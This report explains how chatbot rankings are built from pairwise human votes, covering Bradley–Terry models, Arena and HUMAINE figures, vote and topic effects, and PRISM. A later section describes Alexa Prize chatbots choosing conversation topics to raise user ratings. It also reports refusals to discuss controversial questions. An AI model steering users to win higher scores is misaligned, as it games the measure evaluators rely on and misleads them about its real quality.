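Recruitment sites could do more about AI use than any single organiser, because they see the same workers in many studies. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the submissions with AI help, and removing them would have cut the overall rate of AI use from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Workers currently have little to lose by using AI, since they were paid for 99.6 per cent of the submissions in which they had used it. These included all 60 submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the researchers had decided whether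 to pay.

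## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

The simplest way to rank chatbots from pairwise votes is to count how often each one wins. This works if they all face the same opponents, but in large studies and on public sites they rarely do. Suppose X wins 60 of 100 votes against Y, Y wins 90 of 100 against Z, and a fourth chatbot, W, wins 80 of 100 against Z. W has the highest win rate, but it faced only Z, which lost most of its votes against Y too. X won 60 per cent of its votes against Y, a much stronger opponent.

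The counting method also affects rankings in practice. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) had crowdworkers choose between single replies from ten chatbots, with human replies for comparison. On one set of 200 prompts, Facebook's Blender ranked first by the number of opponents it beat, but fourth or fifth under two statistical methods that also account for the margin of each win. Blender had often won with less than half of the votes because many were ties.

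### The Bradley–Terry model

One of those methods was the Bradley–Terry model, which most chatbot rankings now use in some form. It gives each chatbot a strength, s, and assumes that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If X is three times as strong as Y, its odds are 3 to 1, so it should win 75 per cent of the votes. In general:

P(X beats Y) = s_X / (s_X + s_Y)

In the example with four chatbots, let Z have a strength of 1. Y beat Z by 90 votes to 10, so Y's strength is 9. X beat Y by 60 to 40, so X is 1.5 times as strong as Y. The last column of the table converts the strengths to the scale that public leaderboards use.

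| Chatbot | Win rate | Strength | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 13.5 | 1452 |
| Y | 65% | 9 | 1382 |
| W | 80% | 4 | 1241 |
| Z | 15% | 1 | 1000 |

The model ranks X first and predicts that it would win 77 per cent of votes against W (13.5 / 17.5), although voters never compared the two directly. These strengths fit the votes exactly because only one chain of results connects any two chatbots. Real votes contain contradictions, so software searches for the strengths that make the votes most likely.

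Describing each chatbot by a single strength is a strong assumption. If X usually beats Y and Y nearly always beats Z, the model must predict that X will nearly always beat Z, even if Z is good at the one thing X is bad at.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each chatbot's strength stays the same. Elo, the chess rating system, updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) used Elo at first and moved to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. A fixed version of a chatbot doesn't improve or decline, so there is no reason to give older votes less weight.

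### Ties

The basic model has no place for ties. Davidson's extension adds one more quantity, ν, which sets how common they are:

- P(X wins) = s_X / D
- P(tie) = ν√(s_X × s_Y) / D
- P(Y wins) = s_Y / D

D is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The square root makes ties most likely between evenly matched chatbots, which tie with probability ν / (2 + ν). When there is a winner, the odds that it is one chatbot rather than the other are still the ratio of their strengths.

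Suppose X is three times as strong as Y. If ν is 0.22, which gives 10 per cent ties in an even match, X wins 68 per cent of votes, Y wins 23 per cent, and 9 per cent are ties. If ν is 3.7, which gives 65 per cent ties in an even match, X wins 29 per cent and Y wins 10 per cent. X is still three times as likely to win as to lose. But if ties count as half a win for each side, X's share drops from 73 to 60 per cent, so a question that produces many ties makes the chatbots look closer in strength.

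### The 400-point scale

Leaderboards usually convert strengths into points:

points = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(s)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only the gap matters, since adding 100 points to every chatbot would leave all the predictions unchanged:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. The top scores had barely changed a week later, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. The table shows some of the top ten models for 23 to 29 November and their scores with 95 per cent margins of error.

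| Place | Model | Company | Points | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is 24 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)), or 53.4 per cent. Even against the model in tenth place, it would win less than 54 per cent of comparisons. Someone who tried both models a few times would probably not notice which ranks higher.

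Arena's scores seem to use base 10, as in chess, although its description of the scale implies natural logarithms. Arena reports that it multiplies the model's coefficients by 400 and adds 1000. These coefficients normally use natural logarithms, which would make a 24-point lead equivalent to a win rate of only 51.5 per cent. The published margins of error suggest base 10, since with 4,255 votes the margin should be about ±10 in base 10 and ±24 with natural logarithms. A copy of Arena's earlier code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also uses a scale of 400 and a base of 10.

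The main table includes ties, so the 53.4 per cent isn't quite the win rate among votes with a clear winner. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes in Arena's main table and 3,309 in the version without ties, so about 23 per cent of its votes were ties. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was 23 points with ties and 28 without. A 28-point lead means winning 54.0 per cent of the votes that have a winner. Counting each tie as half a win for each model lowers this to about 53.1 per cent, close to the 53.3 per cent implied by the 23-point lead.

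### How many votes a small lead needs

To confirm a lead, organisers need enough votes to rule out luck. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference between two equal chatbots, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If p is the expected win rate and every vote has a winner, the number of votes between the two chatbots is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

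| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 24 | 53.4% | about 1,650 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 19,000 |

Halving the gap between two chatbots roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell them apart. A study with a few hundred conversations can therefore separate a good chatbot from a mediocre one, but it is very unlikely to rank the top ten on Arena correctly.

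Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, with an average of only about 100 votes each, so most of the evidence is indirect, like the comparison between X and W. Arena can therefore compare Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.6 without 1,650 direct votes between them. Given the published margins, the 24-point gap is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is much less certain.

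Arena shows this uncertainty as a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose margin reaches above the bottom of its own. In mid-November, the spread was 1 to 3 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 3 to 11 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Rank spreads are a conservative way to separate models. In the late-November table, the margins of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon overlap, so Arena would treat them as tied, even though a direct test of their 15-point difference would give a p-value of about 0.02. Some caution makes sense with so many models, since testing thousands of pairs at the 5 per cent level would produce many false positives.

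The leader's margin of error may also stay wide, because Arena apparently now collects few or no votes on this model and has removed some old ones. The model's vote total fell from 4,273 in mid-November to 4,262 a week later, according to IT之家, and then to 4,255.

### Choosing which chatbots meet

A vote gives more information when the two chatbots are evenly matched. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expected win rate. This is 0.25 in an even match and 0.09 when one chatbot wins 90 per cent of the time, so a vote on the even match gives almost three times as much information.

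In HUMAINE, their study of 28 models, Petrova and colleagues chose which models to compare using software based on TrueSkill, a rating system that Lee and colleagues also used to rank chatbots. The software estimates each model's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. A new model will tend to be compared often at first, because little is known about it, and later to be compared mostly with models of similar strength.

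Adaptive pairing requires fewer votes, but it makes raw win rates almost useless because, if it works well, strong and weak models alike will win about half their matches. The ranking then depends on whether the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how results against one opponent carry over to another. Early luck can also affect which opponents a model gets, though later votes should correct its score.

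Vote totals can also be very uneven. In Arena's late-November table, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly 20 times as many votes as the top-ranked model. LMArena's published leaderboard code can give extra weight to votes on models with few comparisons. This stops the most common matches from dominating the calculation, but it can't make up for the lack of evidence about a new model.

### Why extra votes can add little

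The figure of 1,650 votes is also valid only if the votes are independent. Votes from the same judge aren't, because a judge who prefers long answers or clicks carelessly will tend to do so in every vote. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, an older chatbot beat Blender by 2 per cent. They found that seven workers had cast 54 votes for a clearly worse reply, and concluded that the result didn't hold.

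A standard correction shows how much evidence is left:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each judge casts 10 votes and the correlation between votes from the same judge is only 0.1, then 1,650 votes carry about as much information as 870 independent ones. Arena encourages visitors to vote as often as they like. Its published margins of error are close to what one would get by treating all votes as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow.

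#### Topics

Votes on the same topic are also correlated, so ten thousand conversations about films give a precise estimate of how X does on films but almost no information about how it does on politics.

Statisticians handle this by treating topic as a random effect, which means regarding the topics in the test as a sample from all the topics that could have come up. If each topic gets the same number of votes and each vote comes from a different judge, the variance of X's average win rate is:

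variance = V_topic / T + V_rest / N

T is the number of topics and N is the total number of votes. V_topic is the variance of X's true win rate from one topic to another, and V_rest is the variance of individual votes within a topic. More votes shrink only the V_rest term. If judges vote more than once, there is a similar term for judges, V_judge divided by the number of judges.

Suppose X and Y are about equal overall, but X's win rate varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. V_topic is then 0.10², or 0.01, and V_rest is about 0.24. The table shows the standard error of X's average win rate in percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is about twice the standard error.

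| | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 topics | 6.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 50 topics | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With five topics, going from 1,000 to 10,000 votes improves the result by only 0.2 points. Spreading the original 1,000 votes over 50 topics would more than halve the error, and the only extra work would be writing the topics.

Under the same assumptions, no number of votes would be enough to detect the 24-point lead with 80 per cent power if there were fewer than 67 topics. With 100 topics, it would take about 4,700 votes. If every vote had its own topic, 1,650 would again be enough. The 10-point figure is only an illustration, and comparing chatbots with similar strengths and weaknesses would take fewer topics.

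The correction depends on what organisers want to know. If a company's chatbot will only ever discuss five subjects, those five are the whole population and the topic term disappears. The term matters when people use results from a few topics to draw conclusions about conversation in general, as they usually do in open-domain evaluations.

Some topics are also more useful than others. Lee and colleagues checked whether votes on each prompt agreed with the overall results, and found that many prompts drawn at random from Twitter and film dialogue did little to separate good chatbots from bad. Using such a prompt repeatedly wastes votes even if it doesn't favour any chatbot.

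### HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues avoided both problems fairly well. Their 23,404 participants made 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, or about 24,000 comparisons. That is about one comparison per participant, so hardly anyone can have taken part many times. People also chose their own topics, so neither a few judges nor a few topics could dominate. The task typically took about 15 minutes, so at £9 an hour, pay for the whole study comes to roughly £54,000 before fees.

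The researchers, who work for Prolific, set up 22 groups by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, such as Americans aged 55 and over or supporters of the Greens in Britain. One person could qualify for several groups. Each group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons and its own adaptive tournament, but the researchers pooled all the votes for the final analysis.

Although the topics were free, the conversations did not vary much in purpose. A language model classified 71.5 per cent as requests for information and 10.5 per cent as requests for personal advice. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9 per cent, followed by sport, technology and cooking. The results therefore measure chatbots more as sources of information than as company.

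#### The five questions

After at least three turns, participants chose a winner or a tie on each of the five questions described earlier. One question asked about the overall winner, and the other four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing a gift, using a different model for each task. They rated 30 qualities, but factor analysis showed that the ratings barely distinguished some of them, such as reasoning and effectiveness at the task. The researchers therefore replaced the 30 qualities with four broader ones.

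Ten per cent of votes on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65 per cent on trust and ethics. A thousand comparisons therefore produce about 900 clear choices on the first question and 350 on the second. The models may be equally trustworthy, but a chat about football or recipes also gives people little reason to distrust either one. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust with conversations designed for the purpose, such as those seeking advice on high-stakes decisions.

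Ties also became more common with age. For the overall winner, they rose from 9.7 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5 per cent among those aged 55 and over.

#### From votes to a national ranking

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model with Davidson's term for ties. It also allows preferences to differ between groups. For a given participant and question, X's advantage over Y is:

advantage = (θ_X − θ_Y) + (u_X − u_Y) / √3

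Here θ is a model's general skill on a logarithmic scale, and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing the sum by √3 keeps it on the same scale as a single adjustment. The statistical model is hierarchical: it estimates from the data how much groups tend to differ and pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero, so a few unusual votes from one group have less effect on that group's ranking.

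The groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so small minorities had far more influence on the raw votes than their share of the population justified. Petrova and colleagues corrected this by weighting the adjustments with census figures from the United States and Britain. They then calculated each model's expected total points from one match against each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

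Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second, and Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed close together. Many models further down were too close to separate. The order depended on the question. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on communication style, while Magistral Medium was second on the flow of the interaction and twelfth on trust. The paper lists Gemini as the winner on communication style in one place and DeepSeek in another.

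#### How much groups differ

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. In Britain, Magistral Medium dropped from second among the youngest group to tenth among the oldest, a larger fall than in the United States.

Some of this movement must be chance. Each chatbot had only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, which leaves a margin of roughly ±8 points on its win rate, although the hierarchical statistical model reduces the noise. When chatbots are nearly tied, a tiny difference in score can also move one several places. But the groups for ethnicity and politics were about the same size as those for age, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much.

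The analysis assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates, and found that particular combinations, such as being both young and conservative, accounted for 7 to 50 per cent of the variation between groups. The effects of these combinations never exceeded 2 percentage points in the United States. The largest in Britain was 8.5 points, but some combinations there had few comparisons, in one case only 26. The study also left out education and gender, and it can't show what people in other countries prefer.

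### Recruited participants or volunteers

Arena has nearly 400 times as many votes as HUMAINE and covers 15 times as many models. It also collects votes quickly. According to IT之家, Gemini 4 Neon had 5,555 by the end of the week it entered the table. Arena's visitors bring their own questions, often because they want an answer, while a paid participant may have to think of something to ask.

But Arena's voters are anonymous and choose themselves, so nobody can weight their votes to match a population. More votes make the margins narrower without making the voters more representative. The ±3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 describe how precisely Arena has measured the taste of its own visitors, and the taste of the public could be 30 points away. (Companies' unequal access to Arena's data is a separate dispute.)

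HUMAINE's participants aren't a random sample of the public either. They had all signed up for paid online studies, and census weights can correct for age, ethnicity and politics but not for the other ways such people differ from the public. Still, the researchers know the voters' demographics, so they can see when groups disagree.

Arena and HUMAINE rank some models quite differently. In November 2026, Arena ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th, DeepSeek V3 177th and Magistral Medium 293rd. All three are so low because newer models rank above them, but that doesn't explain why Magistral is so far behind the other two, when it was close behind them in HUMAINE. If Arena's visitors are younger than the general population, as seems likely, their age can't explain the gap, because young people in HUMAINE liked Magistral best. The gap may come from differences in the questions people ask, the number of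 turns, the languages or the model settings, but the published rankings don't show which.

Arena is the more practical choice for a company that wants to know whether its new model has caught up with a rival, because detecting a lead of a few points takes a very large number of votes. HUMAINE gives better evidence about what the British or American public would prefer, and only it can show whether a model popular with people in their twenties also suits older people.

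## How the choice of topics changes the result

Suppose chatbot X beats chatbot Y in 60 per cent of conversations about controversial subjects, such as abortion, but in only 45 per cent of those about everyday subjects, such as recipes. X's overall win rate then depends on how often each kind comes up:

overall win rate = c × 60% + (1 − c) × 45%

Here c is the share of controversial conversations.

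| Controversial share | X's overall win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | X |
| 50% | 52.5% | X |
| 33.3% | 50% | Neither |
| 20% | 48% | Y |

The chatbots and the judges' tastes are the same in every row. On the 400-point scale that leaderboards use, X goes from 17 points ahead with an even mix of topics to 14 points behind with a 20/80 mix. This 31-point swing is larger than the 26-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena in late November 2026.

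The mix of topics can reverse the ranking of two chatbots only if each is better on some topics. If X won 60 per cent of controversial conversations and 52 per cent of everyday ones, it would lead with any mix of the two. How much topics matter therefore depends on whether real chatbots have opposite strengths, and on who decides what people talk about. Organisers influence the choice of topics through their instructions, and a chatbot can influence it through its replies. Either counts as topic steering if it changes the scores.

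### Topics from a chatbot's own persona

Ji and colleagues compared a run with free topics to a run with ice-breakers. The ice-breakers were persona sentences, which only five of the ten chatbots had in their input.

The overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.984. The same chatbot came first both times, but the second and third swapped places, as did the fifth and sixth. The Sequence to Sequence design with a persona fell from eighth to tenth. The table shows how much each standardised score changed when judges had to discuss the ice-breaker.

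| Design | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-Encoder Transformer | +0.104 | +0.018 |
| Poly-Encoder Transformer | +0.100 | −0.043 |
| Key-Value Memory Network | +0.033 | +0.060 |
| Sequence to Sequence | −0.066 | −0.052 |
| LSTM-based model | +0.019 | +0.003 |
| Average | +0.038 | −0.003 |

If knowing the topic helps, the versions with a persona should gain and the others should stay about the same. The averages fit this pattern, but the gap between them is only 0.041, and chance could easily have produced it. Ji and colleagues did not test the gap for significance, but a simple paired test on the five designs gives a p-value of about 0.27. In two of the five designs, the change favored the version without a persona.

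Their repeat of the free-topic run gives more reason for doubt. Topics were free in both runs, yet the versions with a persona still gained 0.020 on average and the others lost 0.008. Sequence to Sequence with a persona came tenth in the repeat too, so its fall probably had little to do with the ice-breaker. The first free-topic run also correlated slightly less with its repeat (0.969) than with the ice-breaker run.

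The ratings for "The chatbot stays on topic" fit the idea a little better. With the ice-breaker, the versions with a persona gained 0.07 and the others lost 0.02. In the repeat with free topics, the versions with a persona didn't change and the others gained 0.04. Knowing the topic should matter most for this statement, but it is only one of seven statements, and five designs are too few to settle the question.

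The high correlation also doesn't show that topics are unimportant in general. Persona sentences are mostly about pets, hobbies and jobs, and judges who chose their own topics mostly picked subjects they liked (84 per cent in the first run and 86 per cent in the repeat). Both kinds of run were therefore largely pleasant small talk, and a chatbot that was bad at discussing politics could have done equally well in both. The ten chatbots also formed a strong group and a weak group, which keeps any correlation between runs high.

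### Values, controversy and everyday requests

PRISM provides a stronger contrast because Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have some conversations about values, some about a controversial topic and some with no guidance on the topic. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to the 21 models in November and December 2023.

The instructions clearly changed what people discussed. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Conversations about values more often dealt with relationships, religion and finding a job, and controversial ones with abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Of the 22 topics that the researchers' software found, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation. The date also affected the mix of topics. The Israel–Palestine conflict was the subject of 4 per cent of all opening messages,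 probably because the war in Gaza had begun only weeks earlier.

#### Two models with opposite results

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using ratings of the opening replies by 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. They turned the ratings into wins and losses, counting small differences as ties. To calculate the scores, they imagined a person who repeatedly considers another model at random and switches to it with a probability equal to its win rate against the current one. A model's score is the share of time this person spends with it in the long run. With only two models, one that wins 60 per cent of comparisons would score 60 per cent.

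Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Both models are now three years old, so the ranks themselves are only of historical interest, but they show that the reversal in the example with X and Y can happen with real chatbots. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the same people rated the same models under the same rules and only the type of conversation changed.

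Smaller changes in these rankings may be noise. The full comparison has about 168 match-ups for each pair of models, or only about 56 per type of conversation. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

#### Refusals and style

One likely reason for the reversal is that some models declined to discuss controversial subjects. When a participant asked whether trans women should compete against other women in professional sport, Claude-2 and its successor Claude-2.1 gave the same reply, that they had no definitive view. The participant scored the replies 5 and 6 out of 100.

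Kirk and colleagues examined such effects with a regression on 30,049 opening replies. The regression estimates how much each feature of a reply changes its rating when the other features stay the same. Refusing to engage lowered the rating by 9.0 points out of 100, naming the model or its maker lowered it by 3.6, and a stock phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it by 2.3. An extra 100 characters raised the rating by 2.7 points, and ending with a question raised it by 2.6.

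All these features together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings (an R² of 0.06), but they can still distort a ranking. Most of the variation between single ratings averages out over hundreds of conversations, while the effect of a habit of refusing remains. If a model refused 30 per cent of controversial questions and hardly any others, its average would drop by about 2.7 points on controversial subjects alone. However, the regression didn't include the topic or the model's identity, so it can't show how much of the reversal came from refusals.

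In the study's conversations where at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that they preferred models that didn't refuse, because if one of four replies is a refusal, a random choice would avoid it 75 per cent of the time.

#### When a difference in topics looks like a difference in taste

Free choice of topics can also distort comparisons between groups of people. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men ask about aliens more often and GPT-4 is poor on that subject, men will seem to dislike GPT-4, although women who asked about aliens might rate it just as low. In PRISM, people aged 55 and over asked about elections and travel more often than those aged 18 to 24, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region. Topic choice could also partly explain the age differences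 in HUMAINE, where people chose their own topics too. The effect is probably modest, though, because in PRISM the type of conversation and five personal characteristics together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether someone chose a given topic.

### What Arena's visitors ask about

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, using the 14 models that appeared in both Arena and PRISM. They drew 80 comparisons for every pair of models so that common match-ups wouldn't dominate, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, while open models such as Zephyr-7b did better.

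Topics may partly explain why PRISM's results differ from Arena's, since Arena's visitors asked more about coding and other tasks. But the people and their reasons for taking part also differed, and PRISM's limit of 50 words per reply removed the advantage of a long, detailed answer. The reversal between types of conversation within PRISM is therefore better evidence about the effect of topics than the contrast with Arena.

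In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the topics of Arena prompts, using 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had a language model describe each prompt, grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters and sorted these into 53 categories. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so software developers had a large influence on the overall ranking.

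For most subjects, the ranking of systems is close to the overall ranking. The ranking for home maintenance, for example, correlated with the overall one at over 0.93. But the correlation was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. Three of Anthropic's eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, although none was in the overall top 20.

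Some of these differences must be due to chance. Each model had, on average, only about 70 votes with a clear winner per category, so its win rate in a category has a margin of error of roughly ±12 percentage points. But the largest difference is far too big to be chance, even among 2,809 combinations of model and category. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses, which put its win rate there more than eight standard errors above its win rate in the other categories.

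On controversial subjects, the winner may also depend on whether the voters agree with it. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, ranked 16 places lower on these than overall, and it took sides unusually often, though the sample was small. Across all models, replies that took a side won 54 per cent of 81 votes against replies that presented several views. The true figure could be anywhere from 44 to 65 per cent, so there is no clear sign that Arena's visitors penalise one-sided replies, though a different group of voters might.

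#### Adding topics to the Bradley–Terry model

Ranking the chatbots separately for each topic ignores what votes on one topic reveal about another. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, instead let a model's strength vary with the prompt. They used the same Arena data for ten well-known models. The data include ten tags, such as "Code" and "Creativity", and a prompt can have several. On a logarithmic scale:

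strength of model i = b_i + the sum of e_it over every tag t on the prompt

Here b_i is model i's baseline strength, and e_it is how much tag t raises or lowers it. The rest works like the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The rankings for a complex coding prompt and a creative one were very different. xAI's Grok-4 came last on the coding prompt and first on the creative one. Alibaba's Qwen-Max came second on the coding prompt (95 per cent interval: first to third) and ninth on the creative one (95 per cent interval: fourth to tenth).

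Grok-4's last place on the complex coding prompt is less certain than the narrow interval makes it look. The prompt has six tags, and Grok-4 wasn't last on any of them alone. It ranked from first for "Domain Knowledge" to ninth for "Problem Solving" and "Real World". It comes last only when the six effects are added together, which assumes that each tag has the same effect regardless of the other tags. The ranking could be wrong if complexity and code together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

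Most results for single tags are also imprecise. ChatGPT-4o ranked third for mathematics, but its interval runs from first to seventh. These rankings can show that a model is very good or bad at something, but not the exact order of ten models on every topic.

### When the chatbot chooses the subject

In the Alexa Prize, a chatbot could suggest subjects as well as respond to them, so it could raise its rating by steering users toward subjects that were rated higher. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of the first contest, gives average ratings of 3.60 stars out of 5 for conversations about science and technology, 3.51 for travel, 2.63 for shopping and 2.14 for the arts.

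Conversations about science were rated 1.46 stars higher than conversations about the arts. The average rating of all the competing chatbots rose by only 0.40 stars between the start of the contest and the finals, according to Venkatesh and colleagues. If the subject itself caused the gap, a chatbot could have gained almost as much by moving a quarter of its conversations from the arts to science. Teams that wanted to win had good reason to try this, although the estimate is probably too simple, since people who like talking about science may also rate chatbots more generously.

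*Athena 2.0* (2021) describes one chatbot that chose topics this way. Its scoring function selected topics to raise users' ratings and lengthen conversations, the two measures that the Alexa Prize rewarded. The team had about 38,000 rated conversations to learn from. They then compared a version that had a fully personalised dialogue manager with one that used their older rules for selecting topics.

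*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), an account of a later Alexa Prize, recommends steering the conversation towards topics that interest the user instead of those the chatbot handles well. It cites a small study of a chatbot called Iris.

| Users | With personal topic suggestions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| New | 3.22 (2,161 people) | 3.65 (178 people) |
| Returning | 4.02 (360 people) | 2.80 (52 people) |

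Returning users gave much higher ratings with personal suggestions, but new users gave lower ones. Across both groups, the average was 3.33 with the suggestions and 3.46 without. Perhaps the suggestions help only once the chatbot knows something about the user. But returning users chose to come back, so those who disliked the suggestions may be missing from that group.

Suggesting a good subject is a skill, and a chatbot should get credit for using it to revive a dull conversation. But a chatbot can also earn a high rating by steering users to a few prepared subjects, and the two can't be told apart from the rating alone. Venkatesh and colleagues warned of chatbots that please users with highly scripted conversations about a small number of topics, and they measured breadth separately. One of their measures was entropy, −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the share of a chatbot's conversations on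 each subject. With five subjects, a chatbot that covers them equally has an entropy of 2.32. One that spends 80 per cent of its conversations on films and 5 per cent on each of the others has an entropy of 1.12.

One measure of breadth combined entropy with how evenly users rated a chatbot across subjects. Its correlation with ordinary users' ratings was only 0.24, which chance could explain. Depth, the average number of turns in a row on one subject, had a correlation of 0.73. Teams that wanted high ratings therefore had little reason to cover many subjects and possibly a good reason to stay on a few. However, entropy can't distinguish between a chatbot that steers people towards films and one whose users happen to love them.

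#### A contest where the builders chose the topics

The first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, gave the builders of the programs even more control. Ten judges chatted with six programs and two people through eight terminals, according to Shieber, who was one of the referees. The organisers thought no program could cope with an unrestricted conversation, so each terminal had one topic, and the judges had to stay on it and avoid "trickery or guile". The builders picked the topics for their own programs, including burgundy wines, dry martinis and problems in relationships. The two people chose Shakespeare and women's clothing.

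The judges spent about seven minutes at each terminal, then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won among the programs, and five of the ten judges thought it was human.

Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic. Weintraub's program often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed, or answered with something irrelevant. Such a reply would have been an obvious failure in a conversation about burgundy wines, but in a whimsical one it could pass for a deliberate joke, so the choice of topic disguised the program's worst fault. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and deserved to win for it.

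The topics also affected how judges saw the people. Three judges took the woman who discussed Shakespeare for a machine, at least one of them because she knew too much. Judges may also have mistaken some programs for people for a reason unrelated to the topics. Equipment failures had reduced the number of people from four to two, and the judges knew that at least two terminals had a person behind them. A judge who took one of the two people for a machine therefore had to count at least one program as human.

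Education Week's *Ed-Tech Policy* (1993) describes a later round of the contest in which judges again had one topic per terminal, such as abortion, cooking or pets, and referees monitored the conversations. Because each program had a different topic, nobody could tell whether the top-rated one conversed best or just had the easiest topic.

### What organisers can do about it

**Giving every system the same topics** removes the advantage that Weintraub had. If every chatbot discusses burgundy wines, none can win by avoiding them. It also prevents one chatbot from getting more easy topics by luck, which matters most in small studies. But the result still depends on which topics the organisers put in the pool. In the example with X and Y, the winner depends on the mix of topics even when both chatbots get the same ones. A shared topic can also favour a chatbot whose training data included it.

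Using the same topics also does not remove differences between judges. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which several people had happened to rate the same reply to the same message. The highest and lowest ratings in each case differed by 35 points out of 100 on average. Eight people rated the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it scores from 21 to 100. When one person rated the same reply twice, the scores differed by only 6 points on average.

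A chatbot can still leave the assigned topic during the conversation. Organisers can record each change of topic and who made it, as Ji and colleagues did with their topic button, and check whether a chatbot's ratings depend on leaving difficult topics. Forbidding all changes would be too strict, since people change the subject in ordinary conversation.

**Results by topic.** Readers learn far more from X's separate scores of 60 per cent on controversial subjects and 45 per cent on everyday ones than from any single average. Splitting the results leaves fewer votes for each topic, which is a serious problem when the differences are small, as the wide intervals in the study by Avelar Menendez and colleagues show. But when two chatbots have opposite strengths, separate results can require fewer votes than an overall result. By the formula in the previous section, it takes about 200 votes to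 detect X's lead on controversial subjects and about 780 to detect Y's on everyday ones. With an even mix of topics, it takes about 3,100 to detect X's overall lead of 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, because the two larger differences nearly cancel out.

Organisers should choose the categories before they see the results. Otherwise, with dozens of categories, almost every company could find one in which its chatbot comes first. For some subjects, votes alone are also not enough. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematical questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly, and found that people picked the correct answer only 74 per cent of the time. A mathematics ranking based on votes therefore partly measures how attractively the models explain their answers.

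If organisers know each chatbot's win rate by topic, they can calculate its overall result for any mix of topics. For example, a company whose customers raise controversial subjects in 20 per cent of conversations would use that share in the formula at the start of this section, even if the judges discussed those subjects more or less often.

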